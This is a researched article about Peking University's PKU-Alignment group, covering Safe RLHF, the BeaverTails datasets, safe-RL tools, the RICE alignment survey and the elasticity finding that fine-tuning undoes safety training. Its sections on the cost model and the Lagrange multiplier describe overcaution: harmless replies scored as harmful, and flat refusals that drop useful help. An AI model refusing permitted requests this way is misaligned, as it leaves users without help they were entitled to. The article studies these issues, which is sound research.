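# PKU-Alignment: Peking University's AI alignment research group

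## How the group began: reinforcement learning at Peking University, to early 2023

PKU-Alignment is a research group at Peking University in Beijing that studies how to make AI systems safe and keep them in line with what people want. Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, leads it. Outside China, the group is known mainly for Safe RLHF, a method for training a language model to be helpful while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. The group also released BeaverTails, a dataset of human safety judgements, and led the 2023 survey *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*. Its oldest code trains simulated robots to do a job without breaking things. The group later applied the mathematics of that problem to chatbots, and on GitHub, where it publishes code, it describes itself as a team working on large language models.

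### Alignment, human feedback and constraints

Alignment means making an AI system act in line with human intentions and values. A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, and can then continue almost any document, whether helpful or harmful. Developers want it to give good answers, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the formula from people's choices. The model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. With many thousands of these comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number, so that the answers people picked get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. Then comes reinforcement learning proper, which is trial and error with a score: the language model writes answers, the reward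 model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. (In the field's vocabulary the system that acts is the agent, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. In RLHF the language model is the policy and a written answer is the action.)

Reinforcement learning judges behavior by a single score, which is awkward when people want two things that conflict. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, mention self-driving cars that value speed over safety. An engineer can subtract a penalty from the score for dangerous driving, but has to guess how big it should be. The car will still speed if the penalty is too small, and won't drive at all if it is too large.

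Safe reinforcement learning keeps reward and harm as separate quantities and looks for the most reward available while harm stays under a stated limit. The standard statement of the problem, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, also use, is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent sees the state of its surroundings, acts, collects a reward $R_t$ and incurs costs $C_{i,t}$, one for each kind of harm $i$. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

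$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C_{i,t}\right]\le b_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward among those that keep the expected total cost of each kind within its limit $b_i$. A person still has to choose each $b_i$, but it is easier to decide how much damage to allow than to set an exchange rate between damage and speed.

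Many of the algorithms for this problem use a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the harm penalty. The agent trains on reward minus the weight times the cost. The weight rises while the agent's costs are over the limit and falls when they are below it. Training therefore adjusts the penalty automatically, so the engineer doesn't have to guess it.

The formula is a weaker guarantee than the word "safe" suggests. It limits an average, so a policy can satisfy it with many harmless runs and a few terrible ones. (Some stricter methods, such as Sauté RL (2022), aim to keep almost every run within the limit.) It also covers only the harms that somebody has defined as a cost. This is easy in a simulator, where the program can check whether the robot hit the vase. There is no such automatic check for language, so in 2023 the group had to build a substitute from human judgements.

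### Yang's route from London to Beijing

Yang came to alignment from game theory. He earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang* also lists posts as a senior manager at the insurer American International Group, principal researcher at Huawei UK and assistant professor at King's College London. His Huawei post was at Noah's Ark Lab, according to the entry *Yaodong Yang 0001* in dblp, a computer science bibliography.

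In those years Yang worked on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once. This is harder than the single-agent case because each agent has to deal with others that are also changing, so the best move today may be a poor one after the others adapt. Yang and Wang (2020) wrote *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective* to give the field a self-contained account of its game theory, which they thought it lacked. Yang's doctoral work dealt with systems of far more than two agents, where many algorithms require too much computation to run.

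The official biographies don't give a date for Yang's move to Peking University, but other records narrow it down. In November 2020, Yang and Wang still listed their affiliations as University College London and Huawei. By 19 December 2022, Peking University's page *Multi-Agent* (2022) listed Yang as in charge of that research theme, with three other members. The group's oldest safe-learning code dates from June 2022, so he had probably arrived by the middle of that year.

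Two versions of his biography show the shift in his interests. The institute's profile, Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, credits him with more than 70 papers and lists his areas as reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems, without mentioning alignment. His biography for the Singapore Conference on AI, SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), dates from December 2023. It credits him with more than 100 papers, lists alignment alongside reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems, and identifies him as head of the PAIR Lab.

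PAIR Lab, short for PKU Alignment and Interaction Research, is the wider body, and PKU-Alignment Group describes itself as a "research interest group" under it. PAIR Lab's *Our Mission* covers reinforcement learning, game theory and alignment, including multi-agent alignment. OmniSafe, one of the group's robot-learning projects, has also had a GitHub address under the name PKU-MARL, where MARL is the usual abbreviation for multi-agent reinforcement learning. This suggests, but does not prove, that the software began under that earlier name.

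### The safe-learning tools

The group worked on constrained learning before it worked on language models. Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai, who later helped develop OmniSafe, were among Yang's co-authors on a 2022 paper introducing CUP (constrained update projection), an algorithm for constrained problems. Ji and colleagues explain that earlier methods, such as constrained policy optimisation, rely on approximations that can occasionally produce bad policy updates. CUP uses simpler first-order updates and relies less on the problem being convex.

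But most of the group's early effort went into tools for other researchers. The table lists its main repositories (public code folders) in order of creation. The star and fork counts come from PKU-Alignment's GitHub page; a star is a bookmark and a fork is a personal copy of the code. The dates for SafePO and Safe RLHF come from the software index Ecosyste.ms, with the Safe RLHF date taken from Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The dates for the other two come from a second index, in RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe* and RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*.

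| Repository | What it holds | Created | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | Safe-learning algorithms, one file each | 5 June 2022 | 415 | 61 |
| OmniSafe | A larger framework for running and extending such algorithms | 19 November 2022 | about 1,100 | 159 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Simulated tasks with costs | 27 January 2023 | 571 | 81 |
| Safe RLHF | The language-model method | 15 May 2023 | about 1,600 | 133 |

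Outside researchers noticed SafePO within months. In September 2022, the review *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* listed it among the public resources for safe reinforcement learning, alongside OpenAI's.

Safety-Gymnasium provides tasks for testing such algorithms. After every step, the software returns reward and cost as separate numbers. In a typical task, a small robot earns reward by reaching a marked goal, which then moves to a new place. The robot's surroundings contain hazards (areas that add cost when entered), fragile vases that it must not touch or shift, pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. Another family of tasks rewards legged robots for running fast but also adds cost for speed. Reward and cost conflict most clearly in the circle task, where the robot earns the most reward by following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted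 zone. The best safe route therefore runs along straight segments instead.

The design follows Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which relied on connecting software that its maintainers stopped updating after 2021. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the tasks directly on MuJoCo, the underlying physics simulator. They added two robots to the original three, made the scenes realistic enough to test agents that see only through a camera, and doubled the rendering speed on ordinary processors. They also added pairs of robotic hands and tasks for several agents, the subject of Yang's earlier work. In some of these tasks, each agent controls a different part of one body. All the agents share a single reward, but each has its own safety limits. The paper analyses 16 algorithms on 54 environments, giving later researchers a common baseline.

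OmniSafe provides the algorithms. OpenAI had published a starter set of four in 2019 but had not maintained it, and the version of Google's TensorFlow software it was written for had since gone out of use. Ji and colleagues list 33 algorithms in their May 2023 preprint, including methods that learn from fresh experience, reuse old experience, learn a model of the world and plan inside it, or learn only from a fixed dataset. A researcher can start a training run in a few lines of code and switch between formulations of the safety problem by changing a single component. Two of the 33, LA-MBDA and SMBPO, were unfinished when the preprint appeared, and later project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms still leave their boxes empty in the checklist of finished algorithms.

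The preprint compares OmniSafe's ordinary algorithms, which have no safety constraint, with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The results for PPO, a standard training algorithm, are mixed. On a task with a four-legged "ant", OmniSafe averaged about 4,296 points, against 2,607 for Tianshou and 1,781 for Stable-Baselines3. On the "half-cheetah" task it came last, with 3,507 against 6,299 and 5,075. Scores varied a lot between runs, and a gap like that can come from settings as easily as from errors. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the basic algorithms work, but it doesn't cover the safety methods built on them, which the developers checked separately against the results in the original papers.

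The list of papers in OmniSafe's project notes is better evidence of use than GitHub stars, which mainly show interest. It has six entries from 2023 and 2024, five of them from the main programmes of NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI, which are leading machine-learning and AI conferences. The developers listed only papers they knew of, so the true number is probably higher. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* recorded 718 downloads in a month, around August 2025, from the main public store of Python packages. This is also likely an undercount, since the newest environments were too large for the store and users had to download them from GitHub. These numbers are typical of a standard tool in a small specialism. Safety-Gymnasium began as a replacement for software its makers had stopped maintaining, but its own upkeep has slowed, with the same index showing only two accepted code contributions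 over a year.

### Institutions, money and work on other people's models

*OmniSafe* lists ten authors, all with Peking University as their affiliation. In the journal version, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) acknowledge public funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, Beijing's municipal science commission and a China Association for Science and Technology programme for young scientists.

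Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, a promotional page from the university's innovation centre in Shanghai, puts Yang's total funding at more than 30 million yuan, a little over four million US dollars. The money comes from the national foundation, the science ministry, municipal commissions and joint laboratories with companies, so some of it is corporate. The page does not say how much each source gave, how much went to alignment rather than Yang's other research, or which years the total covers. The figure is best read as a rough size for his grants across several projects, not as PKU-Alignment's budget.

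Yang also holds positions that connect the group to the rest of Chinese AI. The Berggruen Institute, where he was a fellow in 2024–2025, lists him as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute. The university's Shanghai page also lists him as executive director of the Center for AI Safety and Governance. Neither source gives a starting date. The December 2023 biography from SCAI mentions neither post, which is weak evidence that he took them up later, since short biographies leave things out.

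The Berggruen Institute also credits Yang with a leading role in "the alignment and open-source efforts" for three families of language models from other organisations. Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, released the first, Baichuan2, in September 2023. The second, Pengcheng Naohai 33B, is from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, and has 33 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The third belongs to HKGAI, Hong Kong's generative AI research centre. The profile shows only that work on all three had begun by the time of the 2024–2025 fellowship. If Yang's team worked on Baichuan2 before its release, that work took place within about four months of the opening of the Safe RLHF repository.

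The team's work on each model is less clear. Alignment work on such a model usually means the stages after pretraining, such as gathering comparisons, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning, while open-source work means publishing the model or its code. The Berggruen Institute does not say which of these tasks were done by Yang's students and which by the developers' own staff, and a "leadership role" could mean anything from running the training to advising on it. The claim shows that at least three Chinese developers outside the university brought Yang into their alignment work, but not that any of the three models used Safe RLHF.

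## Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, 2023

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose the better of two answers. When the request is dangerous, they have to judge both how helpful and how harmful each answer is. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed recipe is helpful, because it does what the user asked, but it is also extremely harmful. An annotator who can record only one preference has to decide how much harm outweighs how much help. Other annotators may weigh the two differently, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of unwritten rules.

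In 2023 the group began collecting the two judgements separately, in BeaverTails, and keeping them apart all the way through training, with Safe RLHF.

### The datasets

The questions in BeaverTails come from earlier collections of prompts meant to provoke AI systems into harmful replies, including one from Anthropic. For the first release, Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from Stanford University, wrote at least three different answers to each question. About 70 annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm, privacy violation and controversial politics. A pair counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any category. The annotators then ranked the answers to each question separately by helpfulness and by harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers must come above unsafe ones.

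The safety label covers the question and the answer together, so a request for help with a burglary followed by a refusal is labeled safe. Many other moderation datasets label the request itself unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a moderation system on several datasets, identifies this mismatch as a major source of conflicting labels.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor that also grades each harmful pair by severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and takes national or international resources to repair.

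| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2023 | June 2024 |
| Questions | 16,851 | about 44,600 |
| Safety labels | 333,963, on 99,734 different pairs | about 265,000 pairs |
| Harm categories | 14 | 19 |
| Severity levels | none | 3 |
| Comparisons between answers | 361,903 for each ranking | about 166,800 |
| Annotators | about 70 people | more than 28 people, working with AI |

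To compare the datasets, Ji and colleagues trained three generations of Alpaca on each and tested every trained model against its untrained version. The model based on Llama 2 won 94.0% of the harmlessness comparisons when trained on the new data and 63.8% when trained on BeaverTails. The gap was much smaller for the original Alpaca, which won 86.5% with the new data and 83.7% with BeaverTails. One likely reason is that the original Alpaca had written answers for BeaverTails, so the older data already suited it.

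The rankings are easy to misuse because they mark only the safer of two answers, and both may be harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to assess 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The model judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe, and only 16.0% of the pairs had one safe and one unsafe answer. Training on the rankings alone therefore often teaches a model to prefer the less harmful of two harmful answers. Safe RLHF also uses the safety labels.

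### From judgements to scores

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train two separate scoring models. The reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a helpfulness score $R(y,x)$. For each pair of answers, call the more helpful one $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

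The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices people made. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no particular meaning.

That won't do for harm, because a limit needs a fixed point to measure from. The cost model, $C(y,x)$, therefore learns from the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels together. In its loss, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer with a harmful label and $-1$ for one with a harmless label:

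$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w,x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l,x)\big)\right].$$

The first part ranks answers by harm, as the reward loss ranks them by helpfulness. The second part pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Dai and colleagues describe this second part as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero and lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. In the first round of their experiment, the cost model put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero. A later version, trained and tested on data from all three rounds, did so for 85.83%.

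### The constraint and the multiplier

Ideally, every answer the language model writes would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that for all possible answers, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right]\le -d.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters, and the averages cover the training prompts and the model's answers. The limit $-d$, where $d$ is a safety margin, was 0 in the first round and $-3$ in the other two.

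The main objection to Safe RLHF is that it limits only the average cost, a weakness already present in the robot tasks. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of $-3$ and $+2$. The average is $-0.5$, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful. A stricter limit of $-3$ would make this harder but not impossible, since costs of $-10$ and $+4$ average exactly $-3$.

The language model trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Take an invented case with two possible replies to a harmful request:

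- A refusal has reward 1 and cost $-2$, so it scores $1+2\lambda$.
- A harmful answer has reward 3 and cost $+2$, so it scores $3-2\lambda$.

With $\lambda$ at zero, the harmful answer scores 3 and the refusal scores 1. The two tie at $\lambda=0.5$, and above that the refusal scores higher. A third reply that declines but suggests something useful, with reward 2.5 and cost $-1$, scores higher than both when $\lambda$ is between about 0.17 and 1.5. Above 1.5 the flat refusal scores highest, and the user loses the useful suggestion even though it was already safe, so the multiplier has to be able to fall as well as rise.

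The model and the multiplier take turns. The language model first trains on a batch of prompts with a version of PPO, using the combined score in place of the reward alone. An extra penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Then the multiplier changes:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\left(\bar{C}_k+d\right),$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a running average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The bracket measures how far the average cost is over the limit. Using the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.04, the value in the later rounds, an average one point over the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 4%.

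This back-and-forth can be unstable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that guarantees for such methods often apply to an average over all of training, while developers release the model from the last step. It proposes basing both updates on a prediction of the next change.

### The 2023 experiment

Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt, annotators judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before the reinforcement learning. By the second round, the model could answer most of the existing safety prompts safely. From then on, the researchers also red-teamed the model, attacking it with their own prompts, and added those that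 drew unsafe answers.

Annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also compared the models head to head and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Human judges put Beaver-v3 ahead of Alpaca-7B by 363.86 points for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, these leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons, respectively. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 244.91 and 268.31 points.

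These are large improvements, but the group designed both the method and the test. The evaluation prompts covered the same 14 harm categories as the training data, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions, so the 2.45% figure applies to the kinds of question the model was trained on.

The researchers also tested whether adjusting the multiplier during training worked better than keeping it fixed. They trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, a method known as reward shaping. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Models with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4 still rated them below Safe RLHF. A finer search around those two values might have closed some of the gap, though Safe RLHF is meant to make such a search unnecessary.

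The evidence for separate labels is more mixed. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave one combined preference. But in the larger BeaverTails release, they agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on safety, about the same as for the combined preference. They agreed 81.68% of the time on the simpler question of whether a pair was safe.

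Separate labels made a bigger difference to the trained models, at least at first. In Ji and colleagues' tests for the BeaverTails paper, GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to Alpaca-7B in 85.57% of comparisons for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness. For a model trained on combined labels, the figures were 65.07% and 68.64%. With the PKU-SafeRLHF data a year later, separate labels had an advantage in harmlessness of only 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points, depending on the model, because better data had greatly improved the results from combined labels.

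Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict less than the methamphetamine example suggests, because for many prompts the better answer is also safer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a model trained only to be helpful beat the model it started from on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons.

### Attempts to fix the average

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the averaging problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, counts every cost below zero as zero. Costs of $-3$ and $+2$ become 0 and 2, so the safe answer no longer offsets the harmful one. Safe answers train the model only on helpfulness, and harmful answers carry a penalty whose weight can rise, up to a cap, but never fall.

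Their tests show that the objection matters in practice. The group's released Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of $-12.50$ on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, far below any limit in the 2023 experiment, but 9.42% of its answers still had a cost above zero. RePO reduced that share to 3.92%. For the newer Llama3.2-3B, the share was 23.26% with Safe RLHF and 8.54% with RePO. RePO also slightly raised both models' average helpfulness scores, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

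GPT-4 was a much stricter judge, using a mostly different set of prompts. It rated 51.16% of answers from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca safe, compared with 72.03% from the RePO version. The tests differ too much to compare these results directly with the 2.45% from 2023, but they show how much such figures depend on the prompts and the judge. RePO addresses the objection better, though it only reduces harmful answers and does not guarantee that none remain.

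*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that a model can meet the limit on its training data by luck. The algorithm trains a model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then tests it on prompts held back from training. If the test can't show with enough confidence that the average cost is within the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

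In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of the models broke the limit, though 30 trials are only just enough to support a claim about that rate. In single runs at five limits, Safe RLHF met 0, $-4$ and $-7$ but missed $-9$ and $-12$, while the new method met all five. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 prompts, the new method beat Safe RLHF by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness, and the rest were ties.

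The guarantee still covers only the average cost, so the costs of $-3$ and $+2$ would pass, and it assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on the ranking alone, without the safety labels. Its loss therefore doesn't tie a cost of zero to the border between safe and unsafe, so meeting a limit of zero is weaker evidence of safety than it is in Safe RLHF.

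*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compares the whole distribution of a model's costs, rather than just the average, with that of the starting model. The method can also give extra weight to the worst answers. The paper's cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 88% to 97% for different versions of the new method, so the benefit depends on how the developer weights the worst answers.

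### Doubts about the cost model, and what remains in use

All of these repairs rely on a cost model. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model responds more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply explains that this takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The cost model gave this harmless reply a score of 0.80, where any score above zero means harmful. In a sample of 1,000 answers, human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the cost model rated only 94 as safe.

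Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking part of the loss. They argue that five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the ranking can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison adds two label terms, which weakens this argument. The measurements are more convincing. A cost model that reacts this way would train a chatbot to avoid harmless subjects.

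Their replacement combines a fixed penalty on average cost with a plain classifier trained on 2,500 hand-labelled pairs, which include harmless answers containing alarming words. Human judges preferred the resulting model to Safe RLHF for harmlessness in about 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. In the BeaverTails tests, however, Safe RLHF had done better than versions that used classifiers for the cost. It won 82.57% of harmlessness comparisons with Alpaca-7B, while the better of the two classifier versions won 64.50%. The choice of training examples may matter as much as the loss function.

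The 2023 scores are no guide to how safe a current chatbot is, because they come from a seven-billion-parameter model based on a version of Llama that Meta had already replaced when the paper came out. The separate reward and cost scores and the datasets have stayed useful longer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the trade-off between reward and cost but applies it while the model is generating text, without retraining the model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the group's constrained objective as a test problem and one of the group's released cost models to measure harm.

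Other researchers use the data to test and train their own systems. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers, uses the SafeRLHF data in its tests and finds that different datasets apply inconsistent safety policies. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) pairs unsafe answers from BeaverTails and SafeRLHF with safe answers to the same prompts to train a system that corrects harmful replies. Its developers first relabelled all the examples because their definition of harm differed from PKU-Alignment's.

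## The 2023 survey and the research that followed, to 2026

Safe RLHF covers one part of alignment, which is training a model on human judgements. In October 2023 the group also published a map of the whole field. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, set four aims for an aligned system and named them RICE, after their initials:

- Robustness: the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under deliberate attack.
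- Interpretability: people can understand the system's reasoning, and it conceals nothing.
- Controllability: people can direct the system, correct it and shut it down.
- Ethicality: the system respects society's norms and values.

Ji and colleagues divide the work towards these aims into two halves. Forward alignment is training, which includes learning from feedback, such as RLHF, and learning to keep good behavior under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data. In the video game CoinRun, for example, trained agents often run to the end of the level and ignore a coin that researchers have moved elsewhere. Backward alignment covers assurance (safety tests, red-teaming and interpretability research) and governance by states, companies and outside auditors. What developers learn from backward alignment changes the requirements for the next round of training, so the two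 halves form a cycle.

Many researchers had split the field into outer alignment (whether developers specify the goal they really want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system pursues that goal). Ji and colleagues thought people used these terms in conflicting ways, so they sorted the field by what developers actually do. Their scheme makes methods easy to classify but is less help in choosing between them. For example, in their chart of methods against aims, every kind of governance serves all four aims equally.

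Sixteen of the 24 authors listed in the February 2024 version were at Peking University. The others included two from Cambridge, two from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and one each from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California. They drew mainly on academic papers but also on some forum posts, and asked readers for missing references when they announced *AI Alignment* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. In July 2024, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) presented a shorter Chinese overview, *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)*, at a national conference on computational linguistics. It covers the same four aims. The 2025 journal version of the survey has a new title, *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*.

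Other researchers soon drew on the four-part classification. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes it in its review of the field. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) uses it to argue that systems able to predict the effects of their actions would be easier to interpret and control.

The group's own papers lean towards the training half. The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, lists seven from 2025 with Yang as an author. Three improve training or its data, three test finished models, and one, on elasticity, examines why training fails to last. The lean is clearer from who led the work. Yang is the last author, usually the senior researcher's place, on the elasticity paper and two of the training papers. On all three testing papers, the last author is from another institution. One of these, SafeLawBench,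 tests 20 models on legal questions about safety. They averaged 68.8% on its multiple-choice questions, and none scored above 80.5%. None of the seven papers is about governance, though a linguistics archive is an unlikely place to find one. Most of the group's best-known work, including Safe RLHF and Aligner, also belongs to the training half.

### Elasticity

By 2024, several teams had found that a little further fine-tuning could make a safety-trained model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data was harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that what a model learned from its largest dataset is the hardest to change. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment does, so further fine-tuning tends to push the model back towards its pretrained behavior. They call this tendency elasticity. The paper won a best-paper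 award at ACL 2025, the leading conference in computational linguistics.

The argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens (the words or word pieces it reads) and long codes to unlikely ones. In an ideal code, a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The expected code length for a text $x$ is

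$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}-\log_2 p_\theta(x_k\mid x_0,\dots,x_{k-1})\right].$$

Pretraining minimises this same quantity, apart from the units. Ji and colleagues can therefore treat the model as a compressor and measure how well it compresses each dataset it was trained on.

A compressor for several datasets has to trade off how well it compresses each one. Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers, with a probability on every branch, and assume that a model of limited size learns only the top layers of the tree. When they combine datasets, they average each branch's probabilities, weighted by dataset size. If there is a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, the alignment data gets about 0.1% of the weight.

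Their theorem adds a third, small dataset to represent later fine-tuning. Call the pretraining data $D_1$, the alignment data $D_2$ and the new data $D_3$. Let $k=|D_1|/|D_2|$, which is very large, and $l=|D_3|/|D_2|$, which is very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right).$$

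The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides differ by at most a constant factor. With $k=1{,}000$, the new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in distance between the model's behavior and each dataset corresponds to stretch. The comparison describes the proportions well but is misleading about the cause, because a spring returns by itself when released, while a model changes only if it is trained again.

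The theorem is weaker support than it appears. It describes a model that learns from all three datasets together, whereas developers train in sequence, with the newest data last. It also assumes that the answer probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed pattern, which Ji and colleagues call the theory's main limitation. By the paper's formula, a higher $\gamma$ means better compression, but in the accompanying text they interpret it as worse. If the formula is taken literally, the theorem implies that new data improves the model's fit to both older datasets. The conclusion that alignment gets worse therefore depends on the sign, although the factor of $k$ does not.

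The experiments matter more, and they test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model moves towards its pretrained behavior more easily than away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and saved three snapshots of each along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. The gap was sometimes large (0.2268 against 0.3229 in one comparison for Llama3-8B) and sometimes negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721 in another for Llama2-7B). The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different answers as targets. If earlier snapshots produce more predictable text, that could explain part of the gap.

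The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more alignment training falls back faster. The researchers tested this on two tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone and answering questions safely. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, then on varying numbers of opposite examples. Models trained on more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after the first sharp drop, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the model was already close to its pretrained behavior.

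The safety scores came from the Safe RLHF cost model, which Pandit and colleagues later criticised for reacting to alarming words. But the film reviews, which an unrelated classifier scored, show the same pattern. The models also rebounded when the researchers taught the negative tone first and the positive tone second. A model that has learned bad behavior can apparently rebound too, so elasticity is not a special resistance to human values.

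Rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' performance dropped faster at first and more slowly afterwards. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also showed rebound on film reviews. Rebound also grew with more pretraining in TinyLlama, whose developers had released snapshots taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. This is the most direct test of whether the amount of pretraining data matters, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because later snapshots are also more capable.

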